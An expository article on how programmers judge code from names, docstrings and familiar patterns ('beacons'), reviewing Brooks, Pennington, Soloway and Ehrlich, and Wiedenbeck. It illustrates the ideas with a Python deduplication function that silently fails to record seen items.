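# How programmers rely on names, comments and familiar patterns when they judge what code does

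## Names, comments and familiar patterns as evidence of what code does

Program comprehension is the work of finding out what source code does, usually in order to change it, reuse it or approve somebody else's change to it. According to the usual account, programmers infer what a function is for from its name, the comment above it and the general shape of the code, which they recognize, and they often leave the details unchecked. In principle, a reader can determine what a short program does by following it line by line and keeping track of every value, but programmers are thought to seldom read that way.

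Such inferences are possible because source code has two audiences. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, observes that humans read a program for its meaning and machines execute it, whereas ordinary prose has only human readers. He cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who in 1984 urged programmers to write mainly for humans. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, similarly divide code into an algorithmic channel, which determines what the computer executes, and a natural language channel, chiefly names and comments, which explains the code's purpose to people. People read both channels, but the computer acts only on the algorithmic one, so running a program does not keep the two in agreement.

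### The terms

An *identifier* is the name a programmer gives to a variable (a label for a value), a function (a piece of code that takes inputs and usually returns a result), a parameter (one of those inputs) or a class (a template for a kind of object). *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reports that variable and function names make up two thirds of the characters in large open source projects and about a third of the tokens (single words or symbols of code).

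A computer uses identifiers only to tell one thing from another, so the wording of most names that programmers invent does not affect the result. If a programmer replaces `total` with `banana` everywhere it occurs, the program computes exactly what it did before. *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of the Python reference manual, lists several exceptions. Programmers cannot use reserved words such as `for`, `if` and `return` as ordinary names, and the language defines the meanings of names with two underscores at each end, such as `__init__`.

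A *comment* is text in a program for human readers, which has no effect when the program runs. In Python it starts with a hash character and ends at the end of the line. (One exception is that a comment in the first two lines of a file can tell Python which character encoding the file uses.) An example in the manual has a condition that tests whether a year lies between 1900 and 2100, a month between 1 and 12, a day between 1 and 31, and so on down to the seconds. The comment beside it reads "Looks like a valid date". This saves the reader from working through each comparison, but it describes the condition only loosely, since the condition also accepts 31 February.

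A *docstring* is text at the start of a function in which the programmer states what the function does. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out the conventions for docstrings, defines one as a string literal (a piece of quoted text) that comes first in a function, class or module. Python does not class it as a comment, but it serves the same purpose for people reading the code. Python keeps the text while the program runs, under the name `__doc__`, so that other software can fetch and display it. *PEP 257* recommends that a function's docstring summarize its behavior and cover its arguments, what it returns, its side effects, the errors it can raise and any limits on when one may call it. That is close to a full specification, but the recommendations are "conventions, not laws or syntax". Python does not check the docstring against the code, so a false docstring causes no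 error.

The *actual behavior* of code is what it does when it runs, whatever its names and comments suggest. Programmers also call this its semantics. A piece of code normally has one behavior for a given language, machine and input. If a docstring is inconsistent with the code, the code determines what happens, though that may not be what anybody wanted.

A *beacon* is a visible feature of code that readers take as a sign of a particular purpose. The idea goes back to a theory that Ruven Brooks published in 1983. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives sorting as an example. Many simple sorting methods work by exchanging pairs of values that are in the wrong order, so a swap inside a loop can be a beacon for sorting, as can the procedure name `Sort`. Some writers use the word only for stock fragments of code, such as the swap.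 *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) also includes meaningful names and possibly comments, and proposes defining a beacon as "a typical indicator" of what a program does. This wider sense is more useful because readers see the name, the comment and the fragment together and may draw on any of them.

A beacon's usefulness depends on the reader, since someone who has never seen a sorting routine learns little from seeing two values swapped. Beacons can also mislead, because loops that reverse or shuffle a list swap values too.

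### A function that does less than its name suggests

Here is a short Python function in which every cue a reader might use is in good order and the code is wrong.

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    """Return items with duplicates removed, preserving order."""
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            result.append(item)
    return result
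```

The function takes a list called `items`. It creates an empty set called `seen` (a set holds each value at most once) and an empty list called `result`. It goes through the items one at a time, and if the current item is not in `seen`, it adds that item to the end of `result`. After the last item, it returns `result`.

Anyone who goes by the docstring will expect the input `[3, 3, 5]` to give `[3, 5]`. Tracing the loop gives something else.

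| Pass through the loop | Item | Contents of `seen` | Is the item absent from `seen`? | `result` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | empty | yes | `[3]` |
| 2 | 3 | empty | yes | `[3, 3]` |
| 3 | 5 | empty | yes | `[3, 3, 5]` |

The output is `[3, 3, 5]`, the same as the input. No line ever adds anything to `seen`, so the test succeeds for the second 3 just as it did for the first. It succeeds for every item, so `remove_duplicates` returns a copy of any list of numbers or strings.

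The missing line is `seen.add(item)`, so `remove_duplicates` never records the items it has seen. A correct version appears in a tutorial, *Deduplicating iterables while preserving order in Python*. It uses the same variables, `seen`, `result` and `item`, in the same loop with the same test, and differs only in that line and in the function's name (`dedup`), docstring and parameter. The pattern is common enough that Python's documentation has a recipe for the same job, `unique_everseen`. Python's *Improve comments in itertools uniquification recipes* (2022) gives the recipe's docstring as "List unique elements, preserving order. Remember all elements ever seen."

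A reader has three reasons to believe that this function removes duplicates: its name, its docstring and its loop, which has the familiar parts of such a function (an empty set, an empty list, a membership test and an append). The name `seen` strengthens the impression because it is a natural label for a record of past items, although this function never adds anything to the set. The three reasons are not independent, because the same programmer chose the function's name, wrote the docstring and set out to write the usual loop, all with one intention. Their agreement is good evidence of what she meant the function to do, but weaker evidence that the function does it.

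Changing the names separates the cues from one another:

```python
def f(a):
    b = set()
    c = []
    for d in a:
        if d not in b:
            c.append(d)
    return c
```

The computer runs this version the same way, and `f([3, 3, 5])` still returns `[3, 3, 5]`. Of the three cues for a human reader, only the loop pattern remains. An experienced programmer might still conclude from that pattern that `f` removes duplicates.

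The docstring is also partly true. It describes the function as removing duplicates and preserving order, and the function does preserve order. A reader who confirms this may well trust the claim about duplicates more than she should. Casual testing can mislead in the same way. On `[3, 5]`, or any other list without repeats, the function returns exactly what the docstring describes, and only an input with a duplicate exposes the fault.

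Without its name and docstring, the code in the example has no error. It is a roundabout way to copy a list, and it copies the list correctly. The bug is the mismatch between the code and its name and docstring, which a reader can see only by knowing what somebody wanted the function to do. Alpern and colleagues remark that names are often the only means of conveying that information. A reader who ignored names and comments on principle could not notice this bug, even after working out the code's actual behavior with perfect accuracy.

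### Why readers rely on the cues

It would be easy to conclude that careful programmers should trace everything. They could not, and mostly they would gain little by trying.

Tracing is slow. Casalnuovo and colleagues ask their readers to compare the ease of seeing a correctly named function `quicksort` with the labor of stepping through the quicksort algorithm by hand. Functions also call other functions, so a reader who refuses to trust any name has to trace the callees, and then whatever those call, down through libraries that other people wrote. Even the trace in the table above depends on the unchecked assumptions that `set()` makes an empty set, `append` adds to the end of a list and `not in` tests for absence. Every reader has to stop tracing somewhere and trust a name, so the practical issue is where to stop.

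The cues are also mostly right, and for a reason. Programmers write for later readers, one of whom is likely to be themselves, and Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that this pushes them towards conventional names and conventional code. They put the argument in terms of probability. Let *m* be the meaning that the writer has in mind and ℓ the text she writes. The computer gives ℓ a single interpretation, with probability 1. A human reader avoids computing every statement where she can and guesses from cues in the text, which yields a spread of possible meanings *m′*, each with some probability:

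*p*(*m′* | ℓ), where ℓ = (ℓ_nl, ℓ_al).

ℓ_nl stands for the names and comments, and ℓ_al for how the writer has built the code. Familiar choices in either part raise the probability that the reader arrives at *m*, and odd choices lower it. This is a proposal rather than a finding, but it describes the example well. Both parts of `remove_duplicates` favor the reading "removes duplicates", which is almost certainly what the writer meant. The reader goes wrong only when she treats her guess about the intention as a guess about behavior, and that step is harmless in most code because the code does what its writer intended.

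Names and comments do not always match what the code does. Casalnuovo and colleagues mention misleading function names and stale comments, which were true until somebody changed the code around them. They also point out that even very experienced programmers simulate a program imperfectly in their heads, and so can describe in good faith something that the code does not do.

Whether to check a name depends on how long checking takes and how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that one function name in a hundred is false and that tracing a function takes five minutes. A reader who traced every function would spend more than eight hours for each false name she found. That may be reasonable for software that sets the dose of a radiotherapy machine, but it is absurd for a script that tidies a folder of photographs. The decision also depends heavily on how often the cues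 are false, and that rate may depend on who wrote the code.

Code written by AI models has made this a larger issue. Coding agents built on large language models mostly write code, as Monperrus notes, and people then have to judge code they did not write. A model can produce a function's name, docstring and body from a single request. Because Python's conventions ask for a docstring phrased as a command ("Return the …"), the docstring can repeat the request almost word for word even when the body does not fulfil it.

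### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that programmers "rely on" names and comments can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

Programmers use names, comments and familiar patterns if these cues change how they read code, for instance if a programmer understands `remove_duplicates` sooner than she understands `f`. An experimenter can test this by removing a cue and measuring the effect on comprehension. Even very careful readers could show an effect, since a programmer can take her first guess from the name and still trace the loop.

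Testing whether false cues cause errors requires code whose behavior conflicts with its name or comment, and a question with a right or wrong answer. For example, if a function named `remove_duplicates` actually keeps duplicates, a reader who says that `remove_duplicates([3, 3, 5])` returns `[3, 5]` has made an error. If she hesitates, looks again and answers `[3, 3, 5]`, the false name has only slowed her down. People also make mistakes about code with meaningless names, so a false name accounts only for errors beyond those the same readers would make if the function were named `f`.

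A programmer's answers alone don't show whether she stopped checking once the cues agreed. If she replies `[3, 5]`, she may never have looked inside the loop, or she may have read every line but checked badly, supplying the missing `seen.add(item)` from her memory of the usual pattern. Correct answers are no clearer, because a reader who stops at the name will be right whenever the name is accurate. Von Mayrhauser and Vans use the term "shallow reasoning" for matching code to familiar patterns without analyzing it in depth, and they write that many experts reason this way when they recognize such a pattern. To establish that a particular reader did so, a researcher needs some record of what she looked at and what she was thinking as she read.

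## Theories of how programmers form and check a guess about a program

Ruven Brooks's 1983 theory describes what a reader does between seeing a program's name and deciding that the code fits it. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) explains the theory in detail. Brooks treats understanding a program as the reverse of writing one. A programmer uses several bodies of knowledge to turn a real-world problem into code, and the reader has to reconstruct the connections between the problem and the code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of a firm that wants to hold the right amount of stock. The cost of stock includes overheads such as storage, so the programmer needs to know accounting as well as arithmetic and a programming language. A reader who sees a line that adds two numbers has to trace it back to the storage costs to know why the line is there.

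### From a first guess to the text

The reader begins with a *hypothesis*, her current guess about what the program does. Brooks calls a broad guess about the whole program the *primary hypothesis*, and the reader forms it as soon as she learns anything about the program's purpose. Tiemens gives the example "This program produces invoices" and says that hearing the program's name is usually enough to form such a guess.

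She then derives narrower hypotheses from the broad one. For example, a program that produces invoices probably reads a list of orders, works out totals and prints them. She bases these guesses on what she knows about invoicing and programming, and can make them before seeing any code. She follows one line of guesses down to its details before starting another, and which she follows first depends largely on why she is reading the program.

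The programmer stops narrowing her hypothesis when it is specific enough to check against something visible. She then scans the code for beacons, such as a swap inside a loop, which suggests sorting. The word *beacon* is slightly older than the theory. Fickas and Brooks (1979) used it in *Recognition in a Program Understanding System*, in a design for software that would start from a high-level plan and refine it until it matched actual code.

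If the beacons satisfy her, she *binds* the hypothesis to the code, meaning she marks the relevant lines as explained. She then returns to a hypothesis she has not yet checked. In Brooks's theory, she understands the program completely when she has found code for every hypothesis and given every line one explanation.

While she scans, she may also notice a *strong beacon*, a feature so suggestive that it brings to mind a hypothesis she was not testing. Suppose she is looking for the place where a program prints its invoices and passes a pair of loops that swap values. She isn't looking for a sort, but according to Tiemens she will later be strongly biased towards a sorting hypothesis. Beacons differ in strength because one operation, such as a swap, can serve several purposes. Strong beacons also let a reader form a first hypothesis without a useful name, as with `f`, the version of `remove_duplicates`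 with meaningless names.

Sometimes a reader cannot find code that matches her hypothesis, or finds code that the hypothesis does not explain. Tiemens expects her to reinterpret the code rather than change the hypothesis, because people can seldom think of many other hypotheses that would account for the same behavior. For example, if a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader will go on believing that it sorts them even when she cannot find the sorting code. She is usually right to believe this, since that code may well be in another file.

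Brooks had little evidence for any of this. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe his evidence as self-observation. Controlled experiments on beacons, notably Susan Wiedenbeck's, came later.

### Where the missing line escapes

For `remove_duplicates`, the name supplies the primary hypothesis. A reader who knows the usual method will derive four narrower ones: the function keeps a record of the items it has met, compares each item with the record, copies the new ones into a list and returns the list. She then finds an obvious beacon for each: `seen = set()` for the record, `if item not in seen` for the comparison, `result.append(item)` for the copying and `return result` for the return. She binds each hypothesis to its code, and together they account for every line.

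She misses the error when she checks the first of the four hypotheses. Keeping a record means creating it and adding to it, but `seen = set()` is evidence only that the record is created. If she divides the hypothesis in two, she will look for a line that adds to `seen` and find none. Otherwise, the beacon seems to confirm the whole hypothesis and she moves on. Under the theory, a reader checks until she is satisfied, but the theory doesn't specify how finely she divides her hypotheses.

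When a programmer binds her hypotheses to the code, matching each one to the lines that carry it out, she can detect surplus code because a line that serves no hypothesis remains unexplained. She will notice that a line is missing only if she has already formed a hypothesis that requires it and finds no matching code.

Tiemens gives another case in which a beacon is weaker evidence than it seems. In Pascal, a programmer can declare `PI` as a constant, and that one line establishes that `PI` is 3.1415 throughout the program. In COBOL, the reader also has to check that no later statement changes the value. `seen` requires a similar search, but for a statement that does change the set, because the line that creates it doesn't show whether it ever holds anything.

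### Programming plans and rules of discourse

Brooks's theory does not specify what a reader must know to expect a line such as `seen.add(item)`. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge. *Programming plans* are stock fragments of code for common jobs. *Rules of discourse* are the conventions programmers follow when they combine plans into programs.

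A plan has parts, each with a role. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, describes a counter plan, which sets a variable to zero and then repeatedly adds one to it. A plan for computing an average includes the counter plan. She suggests that programmers know hundreds of plans, perhaps thousands.

A reader who knows a plan can skip details because she can reconstruct them from the plan when needed. In Pennington's summary of the plan theory, part of a pattern is enough to bring a plan to mind, and the reader then either looks for the confirming details or assumes they are there. An expert reading `remove_duplicates` has a plan in which `seen.add(item)` is a standard part. She finds the bug if she looks for that line, but if she assumes it is there, she fills it in mentally and misses the bug. A novice who lacks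 the plan can neither look for the line nor assume it is there.

Rules of discourse are programming conventions that a reader may take for granted. The best known is that a variable's name reflects its use. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list others: a program contains no code that never runs, a programmer tests for a condition only if it could be true, and a piece of code does not do two jobs in a way that is hard to see. `remove_duplicates` breaks the first rule, because `seen` never holds the items that the function has seen. It also breaks the spirit of the rule about tests, because `item not in seen` is always true. A reader who trusts programmers not to write pointless tests will infer that the code adds items to `seen` somewhere.

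Correct code can break these rules too. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) describes a program that rearranges a table so that all codes of type A come before all codes of type B, and then prints how many there are of each. The variable `Next-A Loc` holds the table position where the next A code goes. It also serves as the count of A codes, which the program prints at the end. A reader who relies on the name will assume the variable is only a position and look for a separate counter that doesn't exist.

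Code that breaks conventions is a particular problem for experts because only someone who knows a convention can draw a false conclusion from it. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this by giving novices and experts programs that followed or broke conventions. The theory implies that experts will lose much of their usual advantage on unconventional code, but not that they will do worse than novices, since they have other skills to fall back on.

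Writers disagree about how to classify this theory. Tiemens calls it mainly *bottom-up*, because the reader starts with lines of code, recognizes plans in them and combines those plans into goals. Von Mayrhauser and Vans call it *top-down*, like Brooks's, because a reader who knows the goal can work out which plans to expect. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a reader can use the same plan in either direction.

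### Pennington's evidence that readers start from the text

Pennington offered the main rival account, in which readers first divide a program into blocks according to its *control flow*, the order in which the computer executes the steps. The three basic kinds of block are a sequence of steps, a loop, and a choice between alternatives. Keywords such as `if` mark many of these blocks, so readers can find them without knowing what the program is for. Readers then work out its purpose by connecting the blocks. Pennington had expected them to work out the purpose first.

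Her first study involved 80 professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN. Each programmer studied eight 15-line pieces of code adapted from working programs, with four and a half minutes for each piece. One piece counted a firm's clients, added up their orders and computed two averages. The programmers answered yes-or-no questions from memory, and their errors depended on what the question was about.

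| Subject of the question | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the client count include the last record? | 21% |
| Data flow (how one value affects another) | Does the client count affect the average? | 28% |
| State (what is true at a given point) | Does a variable have a known value at the exit? | 30% |
| Purpose | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

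Guessing every answer would give an error rate of 50%. Programmers who knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest would have an error rate of 34%. For single operations, the equivalent share of known answers is 70%.

Pennington also tested how the programmers had organized the code in memory. After studying a piece of code, they saw single lines and decided whether each had appeared in it. People tend to recognize an item faster right after seeing one stored near it in memory. The programmers recognized a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same control-flow block than after a line from the same plan. This difference is small compared with the average of about 2.7 seconds for a correct answer, but it was 237 milliseconds among the quarter who understood the code best. The evidence that the effect extends to other programmers (*p* < .04) is stronger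 than the evidence that it extends to other lines of code (*p* < .06).

These conditions were unfavorable to Brooks's theory because the pieces were short and had no comments, and a reader without a program name or a wider context has little to base a primary hypothesis on. Pennington's second study partly addressed this problem. She invited back 40 of the same programmers, the top and bottom quarters by comprehension score, and gave them a 200-line program that a Chicago firm was using to design industrial plants. Introductory comments explained that it kept track of the space for wiring in a building. The programmers studied it for 45 minutes, answered questions, spent up to 30 minutes modifying it and answered more questions.

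After the study period, the programmers still did best on control flow, followed closely by data flow, and made more errors about purpose. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures and only 13% described functions (what the program achieves). After modifying the program, they made fewer errors about data flow and purpose than about control flow. This reversal was stronger among the programmers whom Pennington had asked to think aloud. She took this as a sign that the demands of the task had caused the reversal, rather than the extra time alone.

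Her results count against a strong version of the top-down theory, in which a reader recognizes the purpose of each part at once and fills in the steps later. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's primary hypothesis, because a programmer can know from the first comment that a program allocates space for cables and still not know whether it produces a particular report. The order in which people can answer questions from memory may also differ from the order in which they formed their ideas, and some of the questions about purpose may have been harder. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes a broader measurement problem in the field, where studies use such different tasks and measures that it is unclear whether they are measuring the same thing.

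Bottom-up reading would not reliably expose the bug in `remove_duplicates` either. The function's control flow is correct, with a conditional inside a loop. The fault is in the data flow, because the function never puts a value in `seen`, and the programmers in the first study knew less about data flow than about control flow. In Pennington's final report, the programmers who understood most kept connecting the steps in the program text to their real-world purpose, while the weakest tended to stay with one or the other. Connecting the two would help more here, because the bug is a mismatch between purpose and code.

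### Moving between the two directions

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combine the theories. In their model, a programmer builds up three kinds of understanding: an account of the program's steps, an account of what those steps mean in the real world, and a top-down set of goals and plans. She can switch between them at any time. For example, if she is working through unfamiliar lines and recognizes a beacon for sorting, she hypothesizes that the code sorts something and starts to look for supporting evidence. If the search brings her to a section she does not recognize, she goes back to working through the lines.

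The idea that programmers switch between top-down and bottom-up reading fits what most of them would report. It also explains how Brooks and Pennington could both be right, since top-down reading suits familiar kinds of program and bottom-up reading suits new ones. The evidence for it was thin in 1995. By the authors' own count, only one experiment on the elements of comprehension had used a program of more than 40,000 lines. A model that lets programmers switch at any moment is also hard to refute unless it specifies when they will do so.

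The reader would go back to reading individual lines if she reached an unfamiliar section, but every line of `remove_duplicates` belongs to a familiar pattern, so nothing would prompt her to.

### Whether readers who confirm a guess stop checking

In Brooks's theory, a programmer who finds a beacon may keep looking for evidence, because she decides how much is enough. If she wants to understand the program completely, she has to account for every line. Two readers can use the same beacons, and one can require much more evidence than the other before she links a guess to particular code.

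Whether stopping would be reasonable depends on which alternatives she wants to exclude. Let *W* be the hypothesis that a function removes duplicates correctly, *B* the hypothesis that it is a broken attempt to do so, and *c* the cues she has found. The odds after she has seen the cues are

*p*(*W* | *c*) / *p*(*B* | *c*) = [*p*(*W*) / *p*(*B*)] × [*p*(*c* | *W*) / *p*(*c* | *B*)].

A version that lacks only `seen.add(item)` has the same name, empty set and test as a correct one. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. If 49 in 50 such functions work (an invented figure), the odds are 49 to 1 before she looks for the beacons and about the same afterwards. The beacons are excellent evidence that the function is not a sort, but a reader who checks only for them learns almost nothing about whether it works.

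These sources do not settle whether readers do stop there. Pennington's phrase about details that readers seek or assume summarizes a theory, not a result. She did not measure how confident her programmers were, though from casual observation she suspected that some were very confident despite making many errors. Von Mayrhauser and Vans attribute shallow reasoning to many experts, which supports the inference that readers stop. But they also write that experts drop doubtful hypotheses much sooner than novices do, and dropping a hypothesis because of evidence requires continuing to test it. Experts may well stop in some cases and keep testing in others, depending on whether anything has made them doubt, and a missing line gives them little reason to doubt.

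### What the theories predict

A reader's task should affect which parts of a program she leaves unchecked. In Tiemens's example, a programmer correcting the format of a program's output never explores her hypotheses about input or calculation. She would probably miss an error in the calculation that she would have found if asked to verify the totals.

Experts should depend more on beacons than novices do. Crosby and colleagues found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a program, whereas novices made little distinction between areas. A misleading pattern should therefore reduce experts' comprehension more than novices', relative to how well each group reads ordinary code.

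The predictions about familiarity are less clear. A programmer who knows a type of program well can derive detailed hypotheses from its name, so a false name could mislead her badly. But she is also better able to notice that an expected part is missing. A newcomer has fewer expectations to mislead her, but she may have to rely on the name alone to work out what the code is for.

Brooks's theory would be in doubt if programmers read code the same way, and learned the same things from it, whether its name was informative or meaningless, or if experts paid no more attention to beacons than to other lines. Binding suggests a more specific test. An experimenter could give some readers a function with a line missing and others the same function with a useless line added. If readers noticed the missing line as readily as the useless one, the idea that they check a program by accounting for its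 lines would look doubtful.

The further claim that readers stop checking once they recognize a pattern needs a separate test. An experimenter could put the same kind of omission into a familiar pattern and an unfamiliar one of similar length and difficulty, and ask experts to find it. If the experts did at least as well with the familiar pattern, recognizing it would not have led them to overlook its details.

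## Memory and recognition experiments on beacons

Susan Wiedenbeck tested Brooks's idea of beacons in 1986 with a memory experiment. Psychologists had already used this method with chess players. After glancing at a position from a real game, a master can rebuild most of it, while a beginner can place only a few pieces. The master loses most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The usual explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces.

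The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of program comprehension describes a 1976 experiment by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. He asked participants, who ranged from non-programmers to experts, to memorize two programs, one in working order and one with its lines shuffled, and to write both out word for word. He concluded that experienced programmers store several statements together as one unit. This is evidence that experts remember patterns, but it doesn't show which lines bring a pattern to mind.

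### What experts and novices remembered of a sorting program

Wiedenbeck had experts and novices study a short sorting program and then write down what they remembered. She assumed that the lines people recall well after a brief look are important to their understanding of the program. Tiemens gives the share of lines each group recalled.

| Group | Beacon lines | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
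| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Experts recalled beacon lines better than other lines, and better than novices did. Tiemens reports that only these two differences were statistically significant. Novices recalled the other lines better than beacon lines, and experts recalled those other lines better than novices did, but both differences may be due to chance.

Tiemens also offers two explanations for the novices' reversed pattern. Pascal's markers `begin` and `end` were on lines of their own, and Wiedenbeck counted these as non-beacon lines, although a single common word is easy to remember. Novices also tended to recall the program from the top down, and many beacons were deep inside it. Neither explanation accounts for the experts' results. If anything, the `begin` and `end` lines raised the experts' score for non-beacon lines and made the gap between their beacon and non-beacon scores look smaller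 than it was.

A bigger difficulty is that a programmer can write down a line she does not remember. Swapping two values in Pascal usually takes three lines:

```pascal
Temp := A[I];
A[I] := A[J];
A[J] := Temp;
```

An expert who remembers only that the program swapped two elements can work out most of the code for the swap from general knowledge, whereas a novice has to remember each line. The 77% therefore probably reflects both what experts noticed and what they rebuilt, since Tiemens writes that experts sometimes remembered seeing a sort but not that it was a particular kind, such as a Shellsort.

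When experts reproduce a correct program, an experimenter can't tell whether they remembered a given line or rebuilt it from their knowledge of similar programs. Using a program with a standard line missing could separate the two. For example, experts could study a version of `remove_duplicates` that lacks `seen.add(item)` and then write it out from memory. Anyone who included that line would have rebuilt it, since it wasn't in the version they studied.

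The experiment also does not establish that the experts used the swap to identify the program. They may have recognized a sort from its nested loops and then remembered the swap because they knew that sorts have one. Experts closely associate the swap with sorting in both cases, but Brooks's account also requires that seeing the swap leads them to hypothesize that the program is a sort.

### Supplying a missing line

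To study this rebuilding directly, Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from a program and asked programmers to supply it, without telling them what the program was for. They explained in *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (1982) that the idea came from research on stories, in which people answer questions by filling in events that the text never mentions. If programmers had no plans in common, their answers would vary widely. Novices' answers typically varied, while advanced programmers tended to agree.

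Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, used a pair of programs that compute an average. The participants were students at or beyond the end of their second semester of programming. One group of 47 received a conventional version, which looks like this without its declarations and with a simpler input statement:

```pascal
Sum := 0;
{ missing line }
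repeat
  Read(Num);
  if Num <> 99999 then
  begin
    Sum := Sum + Num;
    Count := Count + 1;
  end;
until Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
Writeln(Average);
```

The other 44 received an unconventional version:

```pascal
Sum := -99999;
{ missing line }
repeat
  Read(Num);
  Sum := Sum + Num;
  Count := Count + 1;
until Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
Writeln(Average);
```

In both programs the user types numbers and enters 99999 to stop. The conventional version leaves 99999 out of the total and the count, so the missing line is `Count := 0`. The unconventional version adds 99999 to the total and cancels it by starting `Sum` at −99999. It also counts 99999, so `Count` has to start at −1. If a programmer writes `Count := 0` in the unconventional version and the user enters 4, 6 and 99999, the program divides 10 by 3 instead of by 2.

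Of the 47 students with the conventional version, 37 (79%) gave the right line, compared with 3 of the 44 (7%) with the unconventional version. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the counts and the argument make the direction clear. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of lines, would have ranked the unconventional program as easier because it is shorter and has less nesting.

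The 41 students who got the unconventional version wrong took 2.42 minutes on average, hardly longer than the 2.26 minutes of those who got the conventional version right. The three who found `Count := -1` took nearly four minutes. This fits the idea that most students applied a familiar pattern and saw no reason to slow down. But three people are too few to establish how long a correct answer takes, and Soloway and colleagues tallied only right and wrong answers, so we can't tell how many of the 41 wrote `Count := 0`. The unconventional version also requires an extra step of reasoning, which some students would have found hard whatever they expected to see.

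Experienced readers did better when a program gave them conflicting cues. Soloway and Ehrlich's 1982 programs printed ten square roots. Each pass through the loop set a value `N` on the missing line, made it positive if it was negative, and printed its square root. The test for a negative `N` is useful only if `N` can be negative, which suggests that the user supplies it and that the missing line is `Read(N)`. A second version differed only in setting `N` to zero before the loop. That extra line suggests an assignment such as `N := N + 1` instead, because programmers who start a variable with an assignment usually update it with another.

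Novices chose `Read(N)` significantly less often when the extra line was present. The more advanced programmers chose it about as often as before, so they gave more weight to the test than to the misleading first value. They answered faster than novices on the version without a conflict and more slowly on the version with one. They evidently noticed that the two cues disagreed and spent time on the disagreement, rather than following whichever cue they met first.

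Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 paper reports two further studies in support of plans and rules of discourse. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) summarize the result as showing that programs that did not follow the usual plans disrupted experienced programmers' comprehension, as the theory predicts.

A blank to fill in also shows the reader that something is missing and where, which real code does not. If `remove_duplicates` had a blank after the `append`, an experienced Python programmer would very likely write `seen.add(item)`. Her answer would show that she knows the plan, but not whether she would notice the omission if the code had no blank.

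### A beacon in the wrong program

The most direct way to test a beacon's influence is to add a swap to a program that doesn't sort and ask readers what the program does. If they call it a sort more often than readers who see the same program without the swap, the beacon has misled them.

Wiedenbeck then studied readers' first impressions of a program. She published a two-page report with Jean Scholtz, *Beacons an initial program comprehension* (1989), and a longer paper on the initial stage of comprehension in 1991. According to secondary accounts, she found that a misplaced beacon gave programmers a false idea of a program's purpose. These accounts support the claim that a false beacon can mislead a reader, but they are too brief to establish the design, the number of participants or the share whom the beacon misled.

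The missing numbers matter because they would show how many of the errors the beacon causes. As an invented example, suppose 12 out of 20 readers call a program a sort when it contains a stray swap. If only 2 out of 20 do so without the swap, the beacon causes most of the errors. If 10 out of 20 do so, the loops or the array probably mislead people by themselves.

A misplaced swap also differs from the fault in `remove_duplicates` because it suggests the wrong purpose. In `remove_duplicates`, the empty set and the membership test suggest the right purpose, but the function lacks a line needed to achieve that purpose. A reader could be good at rejecting misplaced beacons and still overlook a missing line. The unconventional averaging program is more like `remove_duplicates`, since a reader can correctly recognize an average and still get `Count` wrong.

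### Names, headers and the choice of beacons

Wiedenbeck's beacons were lines of code, but names can also be beacons. Gellenbeck and Cook investigated procedure and variable names as beacons in 1991, and Crosby and colleagues discuss their work. If names are beacons, a programmer can create one for any function by choosing what to call it. A false name is then much easier to create than a false swap, which changes what the program does unless the programmer makes it harmless. Later researchers tested names in controlled trials.

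Fix and colleagues mention Pennington's finding that some less skilled experts guessed at a program's meaning from its variable names and did not verify the guesses. This finding is more relevant to the behavior in dispute than any recall score, because it concerns whether readers checked their guesses. It also suggests that weaker professionals are more prone to guessing without checking.

Researchers in the early experiments picked the beacons by "expert intuition", as Crosby and colleagues acknowledge. An experimenter who marks the swap as a beacon is usually an expert herself, and she marks it because it seems typical of sorting. When other experts then remember the swap, their recall confirms her intuition but doesn't provide a rule for finding beacons in an unmarked program. Without such a rule, a researcher can also explain away an awkward result by deciding afterwards that a forgotten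 line was not a beacon.

Crosby and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on the experimenter's choice. They ran three experiments, with 45, 30 and 19 participants, and refined their method between experiments. They collected participants' ratings of parts of a program and recorded where readers looked.

Participants gave a high rating to the function header, the line that introduces a function and gives its name and parameters, such as `def remove_duplicates(items):`. The rating fits Brooks's account of the primary hypothesis. It is also some evidence that names are beacons, though a header contains other cues too. Here, the parameter `items` suggests a collection, and a reader may value that as well as the name.

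Ratings reflect what people think helps them, and people may be wrong about their own reading. They may rate the header highly because teachers have told them to choose good names, or because the header comes first. In the eye-movement records, which avoid this problem, experienced programmers concentrated on a program's important areas more than novices did.

That difference agrees with Wiedenbeck's recall results, and it has the advantage of being measured during reading rather than in a memory test afterwards. But it is evidence only about attention. An expert may look at a complicated line for a long time because it confirms her guess, because she doubts it, or because the line is hard to work out. With 19 participants divided by experience, one or two unusual readers could also shift the comparison considerably.

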